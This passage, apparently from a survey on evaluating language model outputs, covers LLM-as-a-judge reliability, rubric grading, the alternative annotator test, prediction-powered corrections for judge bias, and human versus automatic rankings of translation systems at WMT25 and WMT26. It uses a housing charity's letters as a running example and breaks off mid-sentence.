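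That last study used very small judges to mark answers by GPT-2, so its correlations are weak evidence about stronger models. Yagubyan's judges were also cheap models, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Somewhat stronger judges have done better. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) put 27 of 54 judges in its top tier for agreement with people, including GPT-4.5 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

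None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably make fewer factual mistakes and are less likely to rate an answer higher because it is padded. It is less clear that they would be better at predicting which of two good letters a tenant would prefer.

### Writing the criteria instead of marking the answers

A rubric leaves the judge less to decide. In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from 2025, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, about ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria each answer meets, according to the summary in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or telling a patient to seek urgent care, and adds or subtracts points.

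A housing lawyer could write a similar rubric for the tenant's request:

| Criterion | Points | Does the letter meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for repairs by a stated date | +5 | Yes |
| Lists when the tenant reported the damp | +3 | No |
| Keeps a civil tone | +2 | Yes |
| Cites a law that does not exist | −6 | Yes |

The letter earns 5 + 2 − 6 = 1 point out of a possible 10, or 10%. The lawyer writes the criteria once for each request instead of marking each answer. If physicians marked 20 models' answers to HealthBench's 5,000 conversations themselves, they would read 100,000 answers, and another 5,000 for every new model. With a rubric, they only need to write the criteria and check a sample of the judge's decisions.

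HealthBench's check scored graders by macro-F1, which combines how well a grader identifies the criteria that physicians marked as met and those they marked as not met. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, close to the agreement between physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 6,200 of the physicians' decisions and got 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others.

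The physicians' modest score makes it easier for a model to match them. The check also covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries of health information, and 85% of the criteria it applied were specific to one conversation. The published agreement figures do not measure how well GPT-4.1 applies these specific criteria.

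Scores also depend on the grader. In *MeditronFO*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.4 points lower on the general criteria than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1 as the grader, but higher on the full benchmark, so adding a constant can't make the two sets of scores comparable. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a newer Chinese benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model than a judge aligned with physicians did, and some models' ranks differed between the two judges.

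A rubric can also miss things. A letter that accidentally admits the tenant owes rent loses no points if no criterion covers this. The lawyer could add a criterion, but only after reading the letter. The quality of a rubric depends on its writer's foresight as well as knowledge. For *EvidenceAgentBench*, a single author drafted the criteria, and physicians had not finished reviewing them by November 2026.

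### A test for when replacement is justified

A correlation or an agreement rate doesn't by itself show whether a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule that compares the judge with individual human raters. The rule requires at least three raters and about 50 to 100 answers.

Suppose a charity asks three housing advisers and an LLM judge to each mark the same 100 letters from 1 to 5. For each letter, the charity checks whether the judge's mark or adviser 1's mark is closer to the other two advisers' marks. It then does the same for advisers 2 and 3.

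| Adviser set aside | Judge closer | Adviser closer | Equally close | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 65 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 66 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 68 | 0.36 |

The p-values come from a test that gives the judge a head start, ε, because it is cheaper. Let d be the share of letters on which the adviser was closer minus the share on which the judge was closer. The test asks whether d is significantly below ε:

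t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of letters and s is the standard deviation of their scores. A letter scores 1 if the adviser was closer, −1 if the judge was closer and 0 if they were equally close. For adviser 1, d is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 and s is about 0.59. With ε = 0.10, t is −2.5, which gives the p-value of 0.006.

The charity then applies a stricter threshold than usual, because three tests give three chances of a lucky result. With the correction that Calderon and colleagues recommend, the judge beats advisers 1 and 2 but not adviser 3, so its winning rate is 2/3. The judge passes because the rule allows replacement when the winning rate is at least 1/2.

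Without the head start (ε = 0), the judge would not have significantly beaten any of the advisers. A judge can therefore pass under this rule even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the charity has to decide beforehand how much quality it would give up to save money.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs and four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. This result makes replacement look easier than it is, because an evaluator who tries many combinations is more likely to find one that passes by luck.

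The test requires the same people to label every answer, which crowd raters seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per answer, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, a judge passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.50 may fall to 0.45. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Success depended mainly on the task, so a judge that has done well elsewhere would still need to be tested on the charity's own letters.

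The results of both tests depend on the raters. If the advisers marked at random, a judge could match them as well as they matched each other. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge could also pass with one panel and fail with another, as the experts and crowd raters in SummEval illustrate. If most tenants want a friendly letter and a minority want a stern one, a judge that always scores the friendly letter higher could pass despite never matching the minority's preference. A judge that fails can still be useful if the charity uses some human labels to correct the judge's scores.

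### Can a judge be better than the people it is tested against?

If human labels are the standard, a language model judge might seem able to match people at best. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the further concern that a judge's agreement with people's labels means little if the labels don't reflect any settled opinion.

But a judge can be more accurate than any one rater, and agreement rates can provide evidence of this. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, each rater picks it with probability h, and the judge picks it with probability j. If everyone's mistakes are independent, two raters agree with probability h² + (1 − h)², as in the earlier calculation of rater error, and the judge agrees with a rater with probability

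jh + (1 − j)(1 − h)

In MT-Bench, excluding ties, human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time and with GPT-4 85% of the time. The formulas then give h ≈ 0.89 and j ≈ 0.94, so GPT-4 would have been right more often than a typical rater. These values show that a judge can be more accurate than individual raters even when the raters' labels are the only evidence, but they are not serious estimates of accuracy because the agreement figures leave out the harder cases.

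The argument fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose a confident tone fools every rater in the same 20% of comparisons, and they all choose correctly in the rest. A perfect judge would agree with them 80% of the time, while a judge with the same weakness would agree 100%. A test against these raters' labels would therefore give the worse judge a higher score, as would the alternative annotator test.

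Omar and colleagues gave each item in their simulations a true label, so they knew when the simulated judge was better than the simulated people. Their test made more correct decisions than earlier tests. But the simulated people made random errors around the true label, so the results don't show how the test would perform when real raters share a bias.

High agreement can also hide a judge's failure on rare cases. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), panels of LLMs chose the better of two sentences in a grammar test. They agreed with the majority of a separate group of people about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. The panels were meant to find faulty items, which made up 5.5% of the test, but the LLM panels found only 9% to 20% of these, while a single person found 47%.

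To show that a judge avoids a shared mistake better than people do, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the same kind of rater. Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts using experts' marks as the standard, though the experts could have biases of their own. Karvetski and colleagues used outcomes, which are more independent, and found that their LLM-based scores beat people's ratings in one set of forecasts but not in the other. Evaluators can also plant errors in answers, such as a made-up law in a letter, and count how many the judge and the raters find.

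An explicit rule can also settle some disagreements. About 60% of the WMT25 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions said to give a score of zero to any translation in the wrong variety, and the human raters did, which explains much of the panel's very high agreement. Almaghout and colleagues' four judges had the same instruction but all gave these translations high scores. Because they broke the rule, they were wrong regardless of what the raters thought.

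No such standard exists for a homophone joke. A judge could still predict better than a single rater how funny most people would find it, and researchers could show this by comparing both with the ratings of a large new panel. But if nearly everyone in the intended audience laughed and the judge marked the joke as unfunny, the judge would be wrong.

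## How many human labels can automatic scores save?

The housing charity can afford to have an LLM judge mark thousands of letters, but the marks may be biased. It trusts its own staff's marks more but can afford only a few hundred. It can combine the two by having the judge mark many letters and correcting the result with a small sample of human labels.

### Human-only and automatic-only estimates

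Suppose staff mark both models' letters from 0 to 100 for 100 randomly chosen requests, and model A leads by 3 points on average. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many such samples would equal the lead staff would find if they marked every letter. But any single sample can be far off. If A's lead has a standard deviation of 20 points across requests, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2 points, so a lead of 3 could easily be chance.

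If the judge marks letters for 10,000 requests and its marks vary as much, the standard error is only 0.2 points. But if it overrates A by 5 points on average, the estimate will be about 5 points too high, however many letters it marks.

Gao and colleagues used GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, to estimate differences between machine translation systems. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference 95% of the time, but GEMBA's intervals were very narrow and contained the average difference in human scores only about 30% of the time.

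Biased scores can also put models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used Llama 3 70B's answers to a multiple-choice exam as the answer key for ten leading models. Llama was right 79% of the time, but the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one. The problem is worst when the models are better than the judge. If every question has two options and a model is already right whenever the judge is, the model can improve only on questions the judge gets wrong, so every improvement lowers its score.

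### Correcting the judge with a labelled sample

Gao and colleagues adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to comparisons between two systems. The charity would apply it in three steps:

1. Staff mark both models' letters for L randomly chosen requests. Call A's average lead H.
2. The judge marks the same letters, which gives an average lead of J_L.
3. The judge also marks letters for U further requests that no person has marked, which gives an average lead of J_U.

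The estimate adds the judge's result on the unlabelled requests to a correction from the labelled ones:

estimated lead = λ × J_U + (H − λ × J_L)

The weight λ sets how much the judge's marks count. The formula gives the human-only estimate when λ = 0. With λ = 1, it adds the full gap between staff and judge on the labelled requests to the judge's result on the unlabelled ones.

The judge's bias cancels out because both groups of requests come from the same pool. If the average lead over the whole pool is j by the judge's scores and h by the staff's, the expected value of the estimate is λj + h − λj = h. This holds for any λ fixed in advance, however biased the judge is, even if the judge and the staff score on different scales.

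The same formula can be rearranged to show where the extra precision comes from:

estimated lead = H + λ × (J_U − J_L)

Suppose staff labels put A 3 points ahead on 100 requests. The judge's scores put A 8 points ahead on those requests but only 6 points ahead on another 900. The labelled requests probably happened to suit A, so the charity should lower its estimate. With λ = 0.45, the estimate is 3 + 0.45 × (6 − 8) = 2.1 points.

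The λ that gives the smallest variance depends on r, the correlation between the human and automatic leads on individual requests:

best λ = r × (spread of human leads / spread of judge's leads) × U/(L + U)

If r is 0.5 and the spreads are equal, this gives the 0.45 used above. At the best λ, the share of human labels saved, compared with a human-only study of the same precision, is

share saved = r² × U/(L + U)

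When unlabelled requests are plentiful, U/(L + U) is close to 1 and the share of labels saved is about r². A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and one of 0.7 saves 49%. In the charity's example, the saving is 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5%, so its 100 labelled requests are as useful as about 129 would be without the judge. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, because λ becomes negative if a metric consistently scores the worse letter higher.

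Noise in the human labels limits how many of them automatic scores can save. If 40% of the variance in the human leads comes from raters' momentary slips, a perfect judge could predict only the other 60%, so it could save at most 60% of the labels.

### Savings on six translation datasets

Gao and colleagues tested the method on data from earlier WMT conferences, where people had scored 11 to 17 systems on 1,098 to 1,955 passages per dataset. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 passages with human scores and 800 without. The corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, unlike the automatic-only intervals, and were narrower than the human-only ones.

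The savings were modest. The first two columns of figures below give the average share of human labels saved over all pairs of systems. The last column, calculated from the variances that Gao and colleagues report, gives the approximate saving when people score both systems on the same passages instead of different ones, without any automatic metric.

| Dataset | Best metric | BLEU | Using the same passages |
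|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 1.3% | 56% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 64% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 56% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.3% | 14% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 36% |

On five of the six datasets, evaluating every system on the same passages saved more labels than using the best metric. An evaluator who gives each system different requests should switch to shared requests before paying for a better judge. The best metrics were all versions of COMET or MetricX, which are trained on human ratings, so even their savings depended on earlier human labeling.

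A metric can rank whole systems very well and still save few labels. On the Japanese–English data, BLEU's average scores for the systems had a correlation of 0.94 with people's, but BLEU saved only 1.6% of the labels. Averaging over a thousand passages removes most of a metric's errors on single passages, whereas the saving depends on predicting which system people will prefer on each passage. Metrics' average correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43 for single systems but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems. This is probably partly because people and metrics both give lower scores on difficult passages, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes most of this shared pattern.

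The savings in the table come from the r² formula, so Gao and colleagues checked them by resampling. For each metric, they counted how many fewer labels a comparison needed to reach 80% power. These counts correlated with the formula's predictions at between 0.86 and 0.99. They studied only translation, so the figures may differ for chatbot answers.

### A correction for yes-or-no judgements

A simpler method is available when the judge only passes or fails each letter. The charity needs two figures from a human-labelled sample: the judge's sensitivity (the share of good letters that it passes) and its specificity (the share of bad letters that it fails). If θ is the true share of good letters, the judge passes a share

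p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 70% of the letters, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Then θ = (0.7 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. As a check, if 200 of 300 letters are good, the judge passes 180 of the good ones and 30 of the 100 bad ones, which makes 210, or 70%.

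The raw pass rate is close to the truth here only by luck. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge with these error rates overrates any model whose true rate is below 75% and underrates any model above it, so models look more alike than they are. If 80% of A's letters and 60% of B's are good, the judge passes 78% and 66%, and the 20-point gap shrinks to 12.

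The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both are 0.55, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad letters equally often, and the formula divides by zero. Small samples make this worse. If 90% of the letters are good, a random sample of 20 contains about two bad ones, which is too few to estimate specificity.

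Even a fairly good judge can make this estimate less precise than human labels alone. The table applies Lee and colleagues' variance formula and the prediction-powered one to the example above, with 200 human labels and a practically unlimited number of letters scored by the judge.

| Method | Estimate of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 67% ± 6.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 67% ± 8.2 points |
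| Prediction-powered estimate | 67% ± 5.1 points |

The sensitivity and specificity correction does worst because it uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores the share of labelled letters that were good, which is direct evidence about θ. Ignoring that share is an advantage when the labelled letters are not typical. If the charity labels old letters, of which fewer are good, the correction still works as long as the judge's error rates are the same on old and new letters. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and show that other methods can be biased in such cases.

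### The factor-of-two limit

Chaganty and colleagues proposed essentially the prediction-powered method in 2018, before LLM judges existed. According to Dorner and colleagues, it made human labels only about 10% more efficient with the automatic metrics of the time. The best metrics in Gao and colleagues' study gave an equivalent gain of 10% to 23% on a different task.

Dorner and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could do much better. They proved that it could not, and that the best possible saving is half the human labels under these assumptions:

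- People and the judge each give every answer a yes-or-no score.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, and it uses only the scores, not the content of the requests.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good.

Dorner and colleagues use the last assumption to express the idea that the judge is no better than the model it judges. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 letters are good and the judge makes ten mistakes. The most useful judge of this kind rejects all ten bad letters and mistakenly rejects ten good ones, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and people's is 0.44, so it saves at most 44% of the labels. This limit rises towards 50% as the model and the judge both make fewer mistakes, but never exceeds it.

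A judge can save more labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the model it is judging. If it makes half as many, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four instead of two, which saves 75% of them. This may happen when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the charity is testing a cheap, weak model.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any human labels. If 90% of letters are good, a judge that passes 90% at random will agree with people 82% of the time and have no overall bias. But its verdicts carry no information about which letters are good, so they can't replace any human labels.

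In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the possible savings were usually smaller than the limit. On the multiple-choice exam, they stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions, the saving from using GPT-4 as the judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the saving somewhat, to slightly above a factor of two when the judged model was about five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

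The theorem's last assumption often fails when two chatbots are closely matched. If A wins 55% of comparisons and the judge agrees with people on 70%, the judge's agreement is higher than A's win rate, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. The saving is still small, because 70% agreement means only a weak correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. When the models are nearly equal and the judge's mistakes favour neither, that correlation is about 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. The last column shows the effect on the 784 decisive comparisons that the charity would need to detect a 55% win rate.

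| Judge's agreement with raters | Correlation | Labels saved | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 753 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% | 659 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% | 502 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% | 400 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | 282 |

A judge that agreed with people 70% of the time, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench's most evenly matched models, would save the charity about 125 comparisons, which would cost $50 at the earlier crowd price and nearly $11,000 at the expert price. That saving might not cover the cost of setting up the correction for short letters, but it probably would for professional work, provided the judge also agreed with experts 70% of the time.

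### Small and unrepresentative samples

The correction is less reliable when there are few human labels, because the charity can't accurately estimate the correlation and variances it needs to choose λ and calculate a margin of error. Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good systems to see how often a standard test would wrongly declare one of them better, which should happen 5% of the time. With 20 labelled items, it happened in up to 12.3% of trials, compared with at most 5.9% for human labels alone. The error rate was highest when the metric correlated strongly with human labels, which is when an evaluator would most want to use it.

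A permutation test, which compares the result with what would be expected if the direction of each difference were random, kept the error rate close to 5%. It was less likely to detect real differences with few labels, and it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

Adding more labels doesn't help if the sample still leaves out a kind of request that the judge scores differently. Suppose half of the charity's requests are about damp and half are about eviction, and the judge marks letters about damp fairly but overrates A by 10 points on eviction. If staff label only letters about damp, they will find nothing to correct, and with λ = 1 the estimate will be 5 points too high overall. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that such uneven judging can make evaluations biased or unstable, and proposes a method that can use different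 error rates for different groups of answers, though the charity would still need some labels from each group.

Correcting automatic scores would also require human labels for each model, because an automatic judge can score one model accurately and another too high. At WMT25, for example, the organisers could have used human scores to correct the automatic results for the systems that had them, but they had no direct way to measure the metrics' bias on the other systems.

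Automatic scores also can't replace a larger panel. They reduce the uncertainty from labelling only some of the requests, but not the uncertainty from asking only some of the possible raters. With four raters, the charity's standard error would still be at least 2.5 points, however good the judge is. Gao and colleagues' calculations leave out disagreement between raters, so their margins of error don't include this second kind of uncertainty.

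### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Unbiased here means that the estimate matches the raters' judgements on average. If those judgements are wrong, the correction moves the estimate towards the mistake. In the earlier example, A wins 56% of comparisons because raters often pick the longer letter, although A's letters are better for only 45% of requests. A judge that ignored length and always chose correctly would put A's win rate at 45%. With λ = 1, the charity would measure an average gap of 11 points between this judge and the raters, treat the gap as the judge's bias, and change the correct 45% to 56%.

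The size of the saving does not show whether the raters' labels are biased. A judge that shared the raters' preference for long letters would agree with them more often than the accurate judge, and so would save more labels. The LLM judge matched SummEval's experts on coherence but not its crowd raters. Taken at face value, those results imply that it would save about a third of the coherence labels in a study that used experts and almost none in one that used the crowd, but this difference is not evidence that the experts were right.

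The charity should therefore spend its money on the quality of the labelled sample, even if it can then afford fewer labels. If a judge agreed 85% of the time with raters who took half an hour over each pair of letters, the 210 comparisons $1,250 would buy would be worth about 410.

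## Have raters compared fine-tuned models and general LLMs at scale?

Yang and colleagues wanted a large, systematic comparison of fine-tuned models and general LLMs on the requests people actually make, but in April 2023 they found none. The housing charity, for example, could fine-tune a small model on 5,000 letters that its caseworkers have sent to landlords and use it for its clients' letters, or it could send each request to a general LLM.

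A study that filled this gap would compare fine-tuned models with general LLMs, testing each fine-tuned model on the task it was trained for. It would cover many tasks, because a result for letters to landlords may not hold for product descriptions. It would use open-ended answers, since a script could score other kinds. Raters would not know which model wrote each answer, and they would provide enough labels to detect a realistic difference. Detecting a 55% win rate would take 784 decisive comparisons, even with perfect raters.

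### Early comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues came close to this comparison in the 2022 InstructGPT paper. They fine-tuned copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic datasets rewritten as instructions. Raters then compared these models' answers with those of InstructGPT at the same size, on requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred InstructGPT's answer to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin implies roughly 400 comparisons, which is plenty to establish such a large lead.

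However, FLAN and T0 each cover dozens of tasks, and the models trained on them were general too, so the experiment tested which training data makes a better general assistant. InstructGPT also had an advantage because the test requests came from the same kind of customer as its training requests.

Studies of news summaries did include task-specific models. In 2022, Goyal, Li and Durrett asked raters to pick the best and worst summaries of CNN and BBC articles. For both outlets, raters most often preferred the summaries by GPT-3, which was only given a prompt, to those by models fine-tuned on news summaries, although the fine-tuned models scored much higher on ROUGE.

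In a study finalized in 2024, Zhang and colleagues explained much of this disagreement. They had raters score summaries by ten LLMs, by fine-tuned models and by the journalists whose summaries served as references in the standard datasets. Raters judged the reference summaries to be poor, and worse than those by the best prompted models. A fine-tuned model learns to imitate the references, which raises its ROUGE score. If readers dislike the references, they will probably dislike the imitation too.

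Raters judged the best LLM's summaries to be about as good as new ones that Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to produce. A model fine-tuned on summaries of that quality might have done much better than the ones in these studies. The results therefore show only that the fine-tuned models of 2022 had learned from bad examples, not that fine-tuning makes worse summarisers. The charity has the same problem if its caseworkers wrote their 5,000 letters in a hurry.

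### Who counts as a translation specialist

Translation is the only task on which large numbers of raters have compared fine-tuned models with general LLMs every year. WMT invites developers to enter systems, and its organisers add translations by general LLMs and online translation services. WMT25, the 2025 round, covered 36 systems entered by developers and 24 added by the organisers. Raters spent over 2,000 hours on it.

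WMT has two tracks, but they do not separate fine-tuned models from general ones. WMT (2026) sets these rules for the latest round:

- A constrained system must have fewer than 20 billion parameters in total, and its developers must release the weights for at least non-commercial use. They may train it on any data and may use larger models along the way.
- An unconstrained system has no limits. Closed models such as GPT belong in this track.

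The size limit is the same one Yang and colleagues used to separate fine-tuned models from LLMs. But a small general chat model could enter the constrained track without any translation training, and a very large model trained for translation would have to enter the other track.

Most entrants also start from a general LLM. Kocmi and colleagues report that a majority of the 2025 entrants used LLMs, most commonly by fine-tuning them. For example, Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues (2025) describe a constrained entry in *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* that was built from EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, a model that already followed general instructions. They trained it further on pairs of better and worse translations, gave it similar human translations as examples, and used a quality metric to help choose its output.

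This is a fine-tuned model by the survey's definition. If it loses to a general LLM many times its size, the cause could be its size, its starting model or the fine-tuning. WMT shows which finished system people prefer, which is what a buyer needs to know, but it can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

### What raters preferred in 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general LLM from Google, was the best system overall at WMT25. It came top in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. The best constrained system was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model from Tencent, which was in the winning group of its category for 10 pairs.

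Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small specialist model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the top systems. If the organisers had relied on automatic scores, they would have concluded that it translated better than the best general LLMs in almost every language pair.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organisers published before the human results, cautioned that automatic scores might favour systems that use re-ranking. Such a system writes several translations and keeps the one that a quality metric scores highest. Some of the translations it keeps are good, and the metric overrates others. A second metric with similar weaknesses will overrate those too. Training a model to score well on metrics, as Tencent partly did, has the same effect.

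Older translation services are a clearer example of task-specific models. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a set of slides by one of the organisers, reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below LLMs on every task. These companies built their services only for translation, so the result is fairly direct evidence in favour of general models. It provides little evidence about specialist models built from a modern LLM.

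The reference translations by professional human translators were in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. Raters may have preferred the machines' wording, or the references may have been careless. In either case, a model that imitates such references perfectly could still lose.

### What raters preferred in 2026

WMT26, held in late October 2026, fixed several weaknesses of the 2025 design. The organisers planned to have people judge every main entry except obviously broken ones, so automatic scores would no longer decide which systems people saw. They also planned to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to make the human evaluation contrastive, with raters judging several translations of the same text together.

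The task also became more open-ended. Each text came with instructions, such as to use a formal voice, follow a glossary or keep the slang and exclamation marks of a social media post. Failing to follow them counted as an error. This change probably helps general LLMs, which are trained extensively to follow instructions, but it also brings the task closer to what people ask for.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the human scores that WMT released, which contain 102,060 judgements of 48 systems. No rater supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations, whereas in 2025 two language pairs had each depended on a single rater. The rankings below are the paper's own calculations, not WMT's official results.

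Their own entry, PseudoRef, gave them a particular reason to look at this comparison. It was an attempt to build reference translations without human translators. Seven models translated each document, some with several prompts, producing up to 26 candidates, and automatic metrics chose one. Sometimes the chosen translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, both general LLMs. Otherwise it came from one of five smaller open models, and in about four out of five of those cases the model was TranslateGemma or HY-MT, which Google and Tencent built for translation.

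The table shows average human scores out of 100 for PseudoRef and the six strongest participating systems. The six systems' scores are approximate because they come from adding each system's published gap to PseudoRef's score.

| System | Where PseudoRef used a general LLM (4,912 passages) | Where PseudoRef used an open model (2,541 passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Lumen | 83.5 | 80.4 |
| Wayfinder | 83.3 | 81.3 |
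| TRIVE | 83.1 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| UvA-MT | 81.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.6 |
| PseudoRef | 81.4 | 65.2 |

PseudoRef was about as good as the leaders when it used a general LLM, and 14 to 17 points worse when it used an open model. The passages where it used an open model were not much harder, since the other systems scored nearly the same on both groups. PseudoRef trailed Gemini by 25.5 points on spoken texts, which came from videos with imperfect transcripts, and by about 13 points on other texts.

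This comparison is weaker evidence against specialised models than it appears, because it is unfair to them in two ways. First, PseudoRef used an open model's translation only when the metrics scored it above all the others, so these passages include many that the metrics overrated. A random sample of the same models' translations might have scored better. Second, TranslateGemma and HY-MT ran once each with their own standard prompts, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini received WMT's full instructions and several versions of the prompt. Some of the gap may therefore come from instructions that the specialised models weren't given.

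Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores of MetricX, the main metric used in the selection, over all the candidates for these documents. MetricX rated TranslateGemma best of the seven models, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini, with HY-MT close behind them. Human raters gave the chosen translations by TranslateGemma and HY-MT average scores of 54 and 53, against 79 and 81 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. MetricX and the raters both rated some of the other open models poorly, but MetricX overrated the two dedicated translation models, as automatic scores had overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT a year earlier and ROUGE had overrated fine-tuned summarisers in 2022.

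Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, found a related weakness when they tested metrics on the WMT25 translations. They used each metric to rank eight translations of each source text, then compared the rankings with the human scores. The best metric's Kendall correlation was 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian. The best LLM judges reached 0.23 and 0.31, still far too low to replace raters for ranking eight decent translations.

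### Which kind of model won in 2026

At least three of the six leading systems used only general LLMs. Two were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 themselves. Another, UvA-MT from the University of Amsterdam, involved no translation training. For that system, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text and then revise the translation seven times. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the drafts in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and the draft with the best record became the entry.

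TRIVE, Wayfinder and Lumen are harder to classify because their names and scores don't show how their developers built them. The top four systems were within about half a point of each other over both groups of passages, so there would be no clear winner even if every system could be classified.

The ranking further down depends on whether one averages the scores by passage or by document. A spoken document counts as one passage, while a software document can contain up to 37. Spoken texts make up about a fifth of PseudoRef's passages but two-thirds of its documents. PseudoRef ranks 13th of 44 systems when scores are averaged by passage and 20th when they are averaged by document. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft rise from eighth by passage to second by document.

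Translations that people wrote from scratch came first either way, although they were available for only some language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scoring method that gave these translations an average rank of 13.3, but placed the corrected drafts first or second in every language pair they entered. Its developers wrote that they could not tell whether the method was right without human judgements. The human scores came later and were higher for the translations written from scratch.

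Some of WMT's sponsors, which include Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Tencent, also compete in its evaluation. Its lead organiser works at Cohere, which entered a system. Raters who don't know which system produced a translation can't easily favour a sponsor, but the choice of texts and rules could still help one kind of system, as the new emphasis on instructions probably did.

### Specialists that their developers tested

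Cohere's entry allows a more controlled comparison because the company has released the same model with and without translation training. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) started from the model underlying Command A+, Cohere's general LLM with 218 billion parameters, and trained it on translation in five steps. The resulting model has the same size and design as Command A+, so any difference between the two should come mostly from the training.

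The size of the improvement depends on the metric. On the WMT26 texts, the translation model scored 83.6 out of 100 on the LLM-based metric GEMBA, and Command A+ scored 76.5. On an older set of texts, the translation model scored 80.6 on the trained metric xCOMET, and Command A+ scored 81.0. GEMBA is also less independent of the translation model's training than xCOMET, because the developers used GEMBA scores to select training examples and one training step rewarded translations that an LLM judge rated highly. A few hundred blind comparisons by people would show whether readers notice the 7-point gain on GEMBA.

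Tencent did ask people about one kind of text. *Hy-MT3* (2026), its report on a newer family of translation models, includes human ratings of translated text from video games. The version with 30 billion parameters scored highest:

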